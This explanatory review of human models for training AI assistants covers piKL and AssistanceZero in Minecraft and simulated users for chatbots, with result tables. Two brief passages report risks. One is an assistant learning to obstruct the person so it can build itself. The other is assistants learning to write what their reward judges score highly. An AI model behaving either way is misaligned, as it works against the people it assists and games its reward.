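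To infer a goal with piKL, an assistant would need a separate Q for each possible goal θ. The formula would give a likelihood for Bayes' rule, and τ would change how much each action counts as evidence. Suppose people play move 1 out of habit 80% of the time, so τ is 0.8 for move 1 and 0.2 for move 2. Move 1 is worth 1 under goal 1 and nothing under goal 2, and move 2 is the reverse. With λ = 1, seeing move 1 favours goal 1 by only 1.5 to 1, because people often play it anyway, while seeing move 2 favours goal 2 by 4.8 to 1. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 would favour the matching goal by 2.7 to 1 in both cases.

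This would be an improvement if the 80% were a habit that people kept whatever their goal. But if the recorded people mostly had goal 1, their preference for move 1 comes partly from that goal. Using it as τ for someone with goal 2 would wrongly assume that they share the preference. Researchers could fit a separate τ for each goal, but nearly every game in a chess archive has the same goal. The Minecraft building game, where Laidlaw and colleagues tried piKL as a model of the players, has a different goal in each session.

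## Eight human models compared in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues set theirs in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals, and used it to test eight human models. They made two of the models with reinforcement learning, three with imitation learning and three with piKL.

### The building game

A person and an assistant share a world of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. At every step, each player can wait, move one cell, place a block or break a block. These choices make over 20,000 actions when each location and block type is counted separately, though the rules allow only a small share of them at any moment. A game ends when the house is finished or after 1,500 steps.

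The goal θ is the plan of a whole house, which only the person can see. The plans come from CraftAssist, a collection of houses that people built when researchers asked them to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues kept some of these houses for testing, so every assistant had to help with houses that were new to it. An assistant can still guess some of the plan from what the person has built so far, because someone who has laid two sides of a rectangle will probably lay the other two.

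The shared reward at each step is the fall in the number of place and break actions still needed to finish the house. A correct action earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Suppose the assistant thinks a stone block belongs in an empty cell with probability p. Placing one there has an expected immediate reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so on that step alone it is worth doing only if p is above one half.

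Before discounting, the rewards in a game add up to the total progress on the house, whether the person or the assistant made it. The assistant has a reason to help because its help speeds up progress. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Laidlaw and colleagues used in training, a correct block placed 20 steps later counts for 36% as much. The reward doesn't include the person's effort, which the team measured separately by counting the blocks the person placed or broke.

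### How the human model reaches the assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it earns. PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, the first assistant contributed nothing, and the best of many variants built only 7% of the house. Early in training, most blocks an assistant places are wrong, so PPO learns to place hardly any. One change that helped was rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. The team warns that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself.

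Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining tree search with a neural network. Tree search needs to know what follows each action and what reward it brings, but here both depend on a plan that the assistant can't see. The AssistanceZero network therefore takes in the game so far and produces four outputs:

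- probabilities for the assistant's own next action
- an estimate of future reward
- for every cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house
- probabilities for the person's next action

To look ahead, the program tries an assistant action, samples a human action from the fourth output and estimates the reward from the third output. It repeats this along many possible continuations. The third output also lets the program handle 10^400 plans, because the program needs only ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells.

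The network learns these outputs by playing alongside a human model. The program draws a house from the training set and shows the plan to the simulated human but not to the assistant. Afterwards, it scores the assistant's guesses by the negative log of the probability they gave to the true blocks, and scores the predictions of human actions in the same way. Training took 500 rounds, each with 64 steps from each of 256 parallel games, for a total of about 8.2 million steps, or roughly 5,500 full-length games.

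With enough training, AssistanceZero's best-scoring guesses about the house plan are the ones Bayes' rule would give if houses came from the training set and people behaved exactly like the human model. It never applies the rule explicitly. Because the assistant learns from the simulated human what an action reveals about the plan, any error in the human model carries over into how it interprets real people's actions.

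One of the assistant's more useful habits depends on how the simulated human behaved in its training games. When the assistant has built a wall one row too high and the person breaks a single block, the assistant breaks the rest of the row. Suppose it was 70% sure that the row belonged there. In training, the simulated human broke a block from such a row 20% of the time when the row was wrong and 1% of the time, by accident, when it was right. After one broken block, the probability that the row is right falls to 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.06), or about 10%, and breaking another block has an expected reward of about 0.8. If the simulated human had accidentally broken correct blocks 10% of the time, the probability would fall only to 54%, and the assistant would leave the other blocks in place.

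When AssistanceZero was trained and tested with a cloned human, it built 27% of the house. The pair finished 80% of the house on average, compared with 71% for the clone alone, and the clone placed or broke 158 blocks instead of 200. A version of the assistant without memory of earlier steps contributed nothing. The goal predictions tended to fit the most recent training houses too closely, so the team added a penalty for moving away from earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18% in a separate test. Turning off the search after training made no difference, so AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

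### Planned, cloned and hybrid players

Laidlaw and colleagues again used PPO and AlphaZero, each to train one simulated human. Both simulated humans can see the plan, and both learned to build houses alone. The PPO human also received a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, which makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational. The AlphaZero human lost 0.2 points whenever it waited. This penalty encouraged it to explore in training but also made it less like a person who stops to look at the plan.

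The recordings for the cloned models came from five people building houses in 18 sessions. Four of the five had played Minecraft before. They worked alone in nine sessions, and in the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The builders and the helper could watch each other's actions but could not otherwise communicate. The team fitted one clone to the solo sessions, one to the assisted sessions and one to all 18. It then added search to each clone to make three piKL models.

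The table gives each model's cross-entropy on the recordings, separately for people building alone and with help. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the clones and the piKL models on recordings left out of the fitting. The "typical probability" is exp(−cross-entropy), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the actions of people building alone. The last two columns show how much of a house each model builds by itself.

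| Human model | Cross-entropy, alone | Typical probability | Cross-entropy, with help | Built after 10 min | Built after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 0.0005% | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 0.11% | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, sessions alone | 2.11 | 12% | 2.15 | 30% | 58% |
| Clone, sessions with help | 2.13 | 12% | 2.06 | 40% | 71% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 15% | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
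| piKL, sessions alone | 2.18 | 11% | 2.37 | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, sessions with help | 2.25 | 11% | 2.29 | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 14% | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | – | 80% | 95% |

A model that spread its probability evenly over 20,000 actions would score ln 20,000, or about 9.9. The PPO human did worse, typically giving a person's action a probability of about 1 in 200,000. Cross-entropy heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the PPO human may still have predicted some actions well. For example, a model that gave half of people's actions a probability of 50% and the other half a probability of one in ten billion would score 11.9.

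AlphaZero scored much better, but it may have predicted people no better than random guessing among the allowed actions. Its score equals that of guessing evenly among about 940 actions. The rules usually allow only a small share of the 20,000 actions, so if fewer than 940 were allowed at a typical step, guessing evenly among those would have predicted people better.

Both of these models also build far faster than people. After three minutes, the PPO human has finished 79% of the house and the AlphaZero human 82%, while people have finished 25%. The clones build more slowly than people. The best one predicts individual actions well but has built only 41% of the house after ten minutes, half as much as people. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this slow progress to compounding errors.

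### What the clones needed

With so few recordings, details of the training mattered a great deal. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising examples, the best clone's cross-entropy rose from 1.89 to 2.56, and the share of the house it built in 20 minutes fell from 71% to 49%. Randomly swapping block types in the recordings, with the same swap in the plan and the world, also helped. A recording of someone building a stone wall from a stone plan could then also serve as an example of building a wooden wall from a wooden plan.

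The clone also predicted people's actions less accurately without the previous action as an input. Its cross-entropy rose to 2.40, which lowers the typical probability it gave to the person's actual action from 15% to 9%. Yet it built just as much in 20 minutes and slightly more in the first ten. The previous action evidently helps to predict when a person will carry on with what they are doing, such as walking in the same direction, but contributes little to building a house.

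A clone with memory of earlier steps also predicted people better than one without, even though in the formal assistance game the person's action depends only on the current state and the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a clone with memory can represent a mixture of people. If the first minute of play looks hesitant, the clone can predict a beginner's actions for the rest of the game.

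The recordings also allow a rough comparison of distribution shift and too little data. On sessions with help, the clone fitted to people working alone scored 2.15 and the one fitted to people with help scored 2.06, so training on the matching kind of session improved the score by 0.09. Adding the nine sessions of the other kind improved the second clone by another 0.07 on sessions with help, and the first by 0.22 on sessions where people worked alone. With so few recordings, more data of either kind was useful. But the comparison comes from only five people and one helper, so it is weak evidence of how other people would react to an AI.

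### How much search to add

As in chess and Go, a higher value of piKL's setting c keeps the model closer to the clone. The next table compares the clone with the piKL model fitted to all the sessions, at three values of c.

| Model | Cross-entropy, alone | Cross-entropy, with help | Built after 3 min | Built after 10 min | Built after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| piKL, c = 10 | 2.28 | 2.61 | 39% | 82% | 92% |
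| piKL, c = 30 | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| piKL, c = 50 | 1.91 | 2.08 | 21% | 65% | 88% |
| Clone without search | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| People | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

A little search corrects much of the clone's slowness while barely worsening its predictions. At c = 50, the model builds 65% of the house in ten minutes instead of 41%, and its cross-entropy on people building alone rises by only 0.02. Increasing the search further, from c = 30 to c = 10, adds seven percentage points at ten minutes but raises the cross-entropy by 0.30.

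No setting matches people's pace throughout the game. At c = 30 the model keeps up with people for the first few minutes and then falls slightly behind. At c = 10 its pace is about right at the ten-minute mark but much too fast at three minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues chose 30 for their main experiments partly because it matched how fast people build, so the match isn't independent evidence that the model is realistic.

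Jacob and colleagues found that the right amount of search slightly improved predictions of human moves in chess and Go. In Minecraft, search made predictions worse at all three settings, slightly at c = 50 and much more at c = 10. This may be because a chess player has to calculate what will happen next, whereas a builder with a visible plan mostly has to choose what order to place the blocks in. Many orders are equally efficient, and search can't predict which one a person will prefer.

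Search also worsens predictions more when people have help, which is when an assistant needs them to be accurate. For the models fitted to all the sessions, it raises the cross-entropy by 0.09 on people building alone and by 0.21 on people with a helper. The other two pairs of models show the same pattern. This is probably because piKL plans as though the other player will do nothing. A person who sees a helper starting on the roof may go and build something else, but the search still values the roof blocks as if nobody else would place them.

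piKL's search gives a probability of zero to any action it hasn't tried, so a single such action by a real person would make the cross-entropy infinite. To score piKL, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore replaced the search's output with an approximation of the policy it would reach after unlimited passes, which gives every action some probability.

### Testing each assistant with every model

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight, playing 100 games per pair. They concluded that the piKL models seemed to produce the best assistants, while the PPO and AlphaZero models produced the worst. Across the eight test partners, the median simulated human needed 241 place and break actions without help. This fell to 227 with the assistant trained on the PPO model, 212 with the one trained on the AlphaZero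 model, between 190 and 204 with those trained on the clones, and between 176 and 182 with those trained on the piKL models. The median share of the house finished ranged only from 84% to 89%.

Three of these eight partners are piKL models, so a median over all eight favours the piKL-trained assistants. Averaging Laidlaw and colleagues' results separately for each group of partners gives a more detailed comparison.

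| Assistant trained with | Actions by cloned humans | House finished | Actions by piKL humans | House finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 189 | 67% | 244 | 88% |
| PPO human | 187 | 67% | 228 | 90% |
| AlphaZero human | 183 | 66% | 214 | 86% |
| Cloned humans | 163 | 75% | 202 | 88% |
| piKL humans | 165 | 75% | 182 | 90% |

With cloned partners, the clone-trained and piKL-trained assistants were equally helpful. The piKL-trained assistants had an advantage only with piKL partners, saving another 20 actions. Excluding the pairs in which an assistant met the exact model it had trained with raises their average only from 182 to 185, so those pairs don't explain the advantage. But the three piKL models use the same search and overlapping recordings, so assistants paired with a different piKL model still had a partner similar to the one they trained with.

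Whether piKL is the better training partner for an assistant that will help people therefore depends on which simulated humans are more like people. The clones predict people's individual actions slightly better, and the two kinds of assistant perform about equally well when tested with them. The piKL models build at about the same speed as people, and piKL is clearly the better training partner when the assistants are tested with those models. An assistant has to interpret single actions and keep pace with the whole project, so neither measure is enough to decide which training partner is better.

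The results for the two assistants trained with planned humans are more convincing, because these assistants did badly with both kinds of partner. With clones, they saved only 2 and 6 actions out of 189. Laidlaw and colleagues take this as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. But the results suggest that the two assistants did badly for different reasons.

The first reason is that the assistant may misread people. The AlphaZero-trained assistant learned to help its own training partner, which needed 346 actions with the assistant and 519 without it. It was much less useful to the slower clones and piKL models. An assistant whose partner always built at top speed might take a long pause to mean that the house was finished.

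The second reason is that the assistant may never have learned to help anyone. It didn't help even the PPO human it was trained with, which needed 401 actions with the assistant and 389 without it. A human model that builds 79% of a house in three minutes leaves an assistant little to do and little time to infer the plan. Carroll and colleagues had a similar problem in Overcooked when agents trained with a competent clone from the start.

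The PPO human took more actions with each of the eight assistants than alone, up to 537 with one of the clone-trained assistants. It may have spent the extra actions removing wrong blocks that the assistants placed before they had seen enough to infer the plan.

### Assistants that learn by imitation

For the remaining experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL model of all 18 sessions. They compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation, in steps similar to those companies use to train language models.

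The first, the *pretrained* assistant, is like an autocomplete program for code. Its network learned from 10,000 games generated by the best clone to predict the clone's actions without seeing the plan. The assistant acts on these predictions when it is confident about the person's next action, and otherwise waits. The second assistant starts from the same network and then learns to copy the experienced helper in the recorded sessions, a step called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). The team tried 540 combinations of training settings for this step to find the best one.

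With the piKL human as partner, the results were:

| Assistant | House finished | Actions by the human model | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 90% | 240 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned on a human helper | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

AssistanceZero had two advantages in this comparison. It was tested with the same human model it had trained with, and it had practised for millions of steps, whereas the fine-tuned assistant had nine recorded sessions of a helper to copy. The comparison shows that a simulated partner can make up for scarce recordings of good assistance, but not how well imitation would do with thousands of them.

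The team left out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually follows fine-tuning in language models. In RLHF, people compare alternative responses to the same conversation. Similar comparisons are difficult in Minecraft because more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard to say whether a single step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

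### Sixteen people build a house

A human study then tested whether the piKL-trained assistant helps real players. Sixteen people each built one house five times, the first time for practice. In the other four builds, they worked once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with the AssistanceZero assistant and once with an experienced human player. The order of these four was random and balanced across participants, because people get quicker at rebuilding a house. Nobody told the participants what kind of assistant they had. According to Laidlaw and colleagues' project web page, each participant had a different house, and none of the assistants, including the human one, had seen any of the houses before.

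Participants rated each assistant's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on a human helper | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Experienced human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone (p < 0.05). The test was one-sided, meaning it tested only for a decrease, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the ratings. Participants commented that they were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the rest. They described the fine-tuned assistant as no help at all.

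The result matters because the assistant had learned how people reveal their plans only from a simulated player, based on 18 recorded sessions, and was still useful to real people it had not encountered before. Most studies of human models in assistance games had tested assistants only in simulation or used a handful of goals.

The participants had an unusually clear goal, because they could see every block of the finished house as a transparent blueprint and had no reason to change their minds. Someone designing their own house might try a window, dislike it and move it. An assistant trained on people with fixed blueprints might treat the first window as a mistake, or start copying it along the wall.

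### What people have not compared

In the study, people tried only the assistant trained with piKL. Nobody has measured how they would have rated one trained with a clone, or with the PPO or AlphaZero human, although that comparison would matter most for choosing a human model. The ranking of the eight models therefore rests on tests with the models themselves as partners.

The ratings can't fill this gap, because AssistanceZero and the fine-tuned assistant differ in training method as well as in human model. The fine-tuned assistant started its training on games generated by a clone, while AssistanceZero practised with a piKL model. The 1.4-point difference between their ratings could be due entirely to practising in the assistance game, in which case a clone would have been just as good a partner.

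The gap between assistants may be smaller with people than in simulation. This was the case in Overcooked, probably because people adapted to the agents. Minecraft players might also learn to leave the foundation to an assistant that digs well, or to place one clear block in each wall before moving on. None of the eight human models learns about its assistant in this way.

To find out which human model is best, researchers would need to repeat the human study with several AssistanceZero assistants that differ only in their training partner. Detecting a difference between the clone-trained and piKL-trained assistants might take many more than 16 people. In simulation, the two differed by about 10% of the person's actions when paired with piKL partners and not at all when paired with clones.

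### Later work

Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a public version of the Minecraft assistant that follows the AssistanceZero set-up but learns from its own user. It begins with only a basic knowledge of the game's commands. After the user finishes a building, the recording helps train an updated assistant. Such recordings could address the small number of people in the original data, and the finished building could label the goal. Gensyn gives no test results and doesn't compare human models.

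*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), a robotics paper, compares rule-based with data-driven models of people, including behaviour cloning, and distinguishes how well a model behaves from how useful it is for training a robot. Similarly, the clone of all 18 sessions had the lowest cross-entropy of the Minecraft models, but the team chose a piKL model to train its final assistant.

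Anca Dragan, who worked on AssistanceZero, also helped develop a method that doesn't infer goals. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train coding assistants to increase a person's ability to bring about the changes they want. The training needs only existing text. A simulated programmer's success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one that had only been fine-tuned. The training doesn't use a human model, but this test used one to simulate the programmer. The team also ran a study with 18 people.

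Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for repeated assistance games that guarantee 63% of the best achievable reward, and they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, under standard assumptions about what computers can do. The algorithms' running time grows polynomially with the number of states, including the hidden ones that only the person observes. If each house plan counts as a hidden state, 10^400 of them would make the algorithms too slow to use. AssistanceZero has no such guarantee, but it can handle that many plans because it predicts them cell by cell.

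That shortcut depends on every goal having the same form. Every plan is a grid of blocks, so the designers could give the network one output per cell. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) considers conversations, where nobody can list the possible goals beforehand and people's goals may change as they talk. It represents goals as statements in ordinary language and has the assistant add, revise and remove them. Conversational assistants also need partners to train with, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) applies the same kind of cross-test to language models that play the user.

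## Simulated users for training conversational assistants

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a blog post may have only a rough idea of what they want, and they reveal it one message at a time. An assistant that learns to give this kind of help by trial and error needs many thousands of conversations, far more than volunteers could easily supply. Researchers therefore have a second language model write the human side, and this *simulated user* is the assistant's human model.

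### A conversation as an assistance game

A conversation can be modelled as an assistance game. The goal θ is the user's *intent*, a short description of what they want, such as a concise rewrite of a text. The state is the conversation so far, the person's action is a message and the assistant's action is a reply. The simulated user is given the intent and assigns a probability to every message it could send next, while the assistant has access only to the messages.

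No simple rule can measure progress on a blog post, so the reward comes from a *judge*, usually another language model. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh and colleagues ran five conversations of up to five exchanges from each starting point. Two judge models read the intent and each conversation, then scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Training made the assistant more likely to give replies like those in the conversations that scored above the average for their starting point.

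As in Minecraft, the assistant learns from its simulated partner how to interpret what people do, so it can misread people who behave differently from that partner. Suppose users are equally likely to be satisfied with a draft or to want changes, and one replies "ok". Satisfied users reply this way half the time. Real users who want changes do so 30% of the time, but simulated ones do so only 2% of the time, because they nearly always explain what is wrong. An assistant trained with the simulated users will act as if the user were 96% likely to be satisfied. The true probability is 62.5%, which is low enough to make a follow-up question worthwhile.

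The intents are less certain than the goals in the Minecraft study, where the researchers assigned each house. Suh and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users never recorded what they wanted. A language model, Qwen3-32B, read each conversation and summarised the user's goal. This is also goal inference, though it is easier than the assistant's because the model could read the whole conversation. If someone wanted a funny speech, never said so and gave up after two dull drafts, the summary will probably leave out that the speech should be funny. A judge with that summary may then give a high score to another dull draft.

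### Prompting a user or training one

A simulated user is usually an ordinary chatbot given written instructions to play one. Suh and colleagues' prompt describes the user's intent and tells the model to put in little effort, leave out details at first and occasionally make mistakes. The model's earlier training as a helpful assistant makes it orderly and cooperative. Like a planner, it pursues the goal more efficiently than people do, although it doesn't compute the value of each message.

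The alternative is to train a model on messages that people wrote. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, did this in three steps to make a family of models called UserLM:

1. They collected 384,336 English conversations from WildChat and divided them so that nobody's messages appeared in both the training and the test data.
2. GPT-4o wrote a general summary of the intent behind each conversation.
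3. They trained a language model to predict each human message from the intent and the conversation up to that point. After the assistant's last reply, the model had to predict a marker meaning that the person had left.

This is behaviour cloning with the intent as the goal label. The amount of detail in the label matters because a model given no intent can't be steered towards a task, while one given every detail just repeats them.

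Naous and colleagues used *perplexity*, which is exp(cross-entropy), to measure how well each model predicted human messages. On conversations from a different collection than its training data, UserLM-8b, which has 8 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 7.4, so it gave a typical word or word fragment a probability of about 13%. A prompted assistant of the same size had a perplexity of 36.3, or a probability of less than 3%. UserLM also predicted human messages better when its training started from a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

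Some of the differences in behaviour were large:

| Test | Prompted GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises when the person would leave (F1 score, 1 is perfect) | 0.01 | 0.64 | – |
| Stays in the role of user | 39% | 94% | – |
| Keeps to its request when the assistant suggests something else | 71% | 95% | – |
| Average probability, from a detector of AI text, that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |

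In the test of staying in role, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually abandoned its role and tried to answer.

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o act as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks. Its average score was 74.6 when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 when UserLM-8b did. They interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people. But nobody gave the same tasks to people, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to the one the assistant would get with them. UserLM-8b also added demands that weren't in the original task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, far more often than GPT-4o did, so part of the drop may come from harder tasks.

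### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues tested simulated users by what an assistant learns from them. They trained separate copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with different simulated users, keeping the judges and the training method the same. Every simulated user in the main comparison came from the same 14-billion-parameter model, either prompted or fine-tuned on WildChat in much the same way as UserLM.

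A study with 283 people then compared the untrained assistant, one trained with a prompted user and one trained with the fine-tuned user. Each participant picked a writing task from a list, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they preferred. The conversation continued from the chosen reply and lasted at least five turns.

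| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Trained with prompted user, against untrained | 50.6% (46.5–54.9) |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% (54.3–61.8) |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with prompted user | 57.3% (53.4–61.1) |

Training with the prompted user made no detectable difference to people. Training with the fine-tuned user helped, although people still preferred the other assistant's reply in a large minority of cases. Participants often described the better assistant's replies as personal and aware of the context, but some found them too long.

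The Minecraft study lacked this kind of comparison, in which people try assistants that differ only in their training partner. But each conversation continued from the preferred reply, so later turns usually built on the work of both assistants, and nobody had a whole conversation with just one. The simulated users also differed in more than their training, since the prompted user wrote its own first message, while conversations with the fine-tuned one opened with a real message from WildChat.

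WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat, helps separate these differences. The assistant reads a real conversation and writes the next reply, which judge models check against a list of about 11 requirements. For this test, Suh and colleagues used different judges from those that supplied the training rewards.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against untrained assistant | Requirements met |
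|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Prompted | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Prompted, with real first messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Prompted, with real first messages and varied personalities | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned, with real first messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

The simplest prompted user and the fine-tuned one differ by 7.9 percentage points in requirements met. Real first messages account for 3.0 of these points, so some of the advantage that people saw in the 283-person study may have come from the opening messages. Varied personalities, such as an impatient user or a careless typist, add another 1.1, but the assistant trained with them didn't significantly beat the one trained without them. The remaining 3.8 points separate the best prompted user from the fine-tuned one.

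The advantage also depends on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the simplest prompted user by 10 to 13 points in creative writing, role play and editing, but the two did not differ significantly in maths and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in maths and coding depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user. Their participants only did writing tasks, so the 58.1% may not apply to people who want help with coding.

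### Unfamiliar users and larger ones

Next, Suh and colleagues paired each assistant with simulated users that had not been used in its training. One of these was a second fine-tuned user, based on WildChat conversations from a later period and with different chatbots. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with prompted user | Trained with varied prompted users | Trained with fine-tuned user |
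|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Prompted, varied personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored highest with every partner, though its lead with the simplest prompted user is too small to be meaningful. The assistant trained with that prompted user scored almost 16 points lower with a fine-tuned user than with its training partner. Some of this drop occurs because fine-tuned users are harder to help. The untrained assistant also scored lower with them, but only by about 8 points.

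In a related comparison, the advantage of training an assistant with a fine-tuned simulated user grew as conversations with that user got longer. The advantage stayed about the same in conversations with a prompted user, whose later messages were no harder to handle than its early ones. An assistant trained only on tidy follow-up questions gets worse when one confused exchange leads to another.

These tests ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but they exaggerated the benefit of training. In tests with the fine-tuned simulated user, training with the prompted user raised the assistant's score by 12.0 points, and training with the fine-tuned user raised it by 21.6. People saw no improvement from training with the prompted user. The judges in this test had also supplied the training rewards, so the assistants may have learned to write what those judges score highly.

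Making the simulated user larger helped only if it was fine-tuned. Assistants trained with the varied prompted user met 57.7% of the WildBench requirements when the user ran on the original 14-billion-parameter model and 59.2% when it ran on a newer 32-billion-parameter model, but the difference was not significant. With fine-tuned users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the figures were 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%.

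Ranking the simulated users by perplexity put them in the right order, but perplexity was only a rough guide to how much the assistants improved. It fell from 4.85 to 4.22 between the two smaller fine-tuned users, but the assistants trained with them were about equally good. It fell less, to 4.01, for the largest, whose assistant was clearly better.

A fine-tuned simulated user has the weaknesses of any cloned model. This one sometimes repeated its previous message, much as the Overcooked clones got stuck, so Suh and colleagues had it try again when that happened. It had also learned from conversations with older versions of ChatGPT, so as the new assistant changes during training, the conversations can become unlike any the simulated user learned from. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time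 to build up. But an assistant that sees only one or two turns ahead may not learn to ask questions that help later in the conversation.

### Simulated customers compared with people

A different test compares simulated users directly with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an AI agent changes airline bookings or handles shop orders for a customer who is normally simulated. They had 451 people play the customer from the same written instructions, then compared these conversations with those of 31 simulated users.

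Their similarity score runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six parts. Four cover behaviour: style of communication, how the customer gives information, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of these four averages several measurements. If a simulated user does something at rate M and people do it at rate H, the measurement scores:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, people were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a score of 48. People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages and GPT-4o in 1%, for a score of only 7. The fifth part compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and real customers, and the sixth compares their ratings of the agent.

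The best simulated user, a prompted DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when Zhou and colleagues compared them with one another in the same way. UserLM-8B scored 62.0, below 11 of the 12 prompted models in the main results. It gave almost twice as many order numbers and similar details per message as people did, and it expressed certainty in 10.6% of messages, compared with 1.0% for people. In some conversations it introduced itself as the customer-service agent. It did well on reactions to errors, where only two of the 12 prompted models scored higher, but that part of the score counts certain words and phrases anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had made a mistake.

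Most prompted models made the agent's job too easy when they played the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with prompted models. It succeeded less often with UserLM-8B and the three other models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. This weakens the argument that Naous and colleagues made from GPT-4o's drop to 57.4, because a lower score can mean that the simulated user is confused rather than more like a person.

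Automated judges can also disagree with people. GPT-5.1's ratings of the agent's overall performance were higher than people's by 18% of the scale. People also judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check, which looks only at the final state of the database, to be successful. An assistant trained with a perfectly realistic simulated user can therefore still learn the wrong behaviour from its reward.

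### Why the two studies disagree

Suh and colleagues found fine-tuned simulated users better for training assistants, while Zhou and colleagues found that one fine-tuned user, UserLM-8B, resembled people less than most prompted ones did. Model size explains little of either result. A prompted model with 7 billion parameters scored 69.5 for similarity, well above UserLM-8B. In the training experiments, even the assistant trained with a 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned user was at least as good as the one trained with a 32-billion-parameter prompted user.

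The tasks are a more likely cause. A τ-bench customer receives a detailed brief with names, preferences and conditions, such as which items to return. UserLM learned from one-line summaries of what users wanted in open-ended chats, so such a brief is far outside its training data. Suh and colleagues expect their own fine-tuned user to have the same problem. A prompted model, however, can attempt any written goal, as a planner can.

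UserLM also started from a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas Suh and colleagues fine-tuned one that had. Starting from an instruction-trained model may have made their simulated user better at keeping to its intent, although Naous and colleagues had found that it worsens predictions of human messages. Neither study tested both starting points on the customer-service tasks.

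The people also differed. WildChat users wrote for their own reasons, which a language model had to guess. The customers in the τ-bench study had known goals, but they were paid to follow a script and had no real parcel to return. A prompted model also follows a script, so comparing it with these customers may make it look more human than comparing it with real ones would. That could favour prompted models over a clone of people who were pursuing their own goals.

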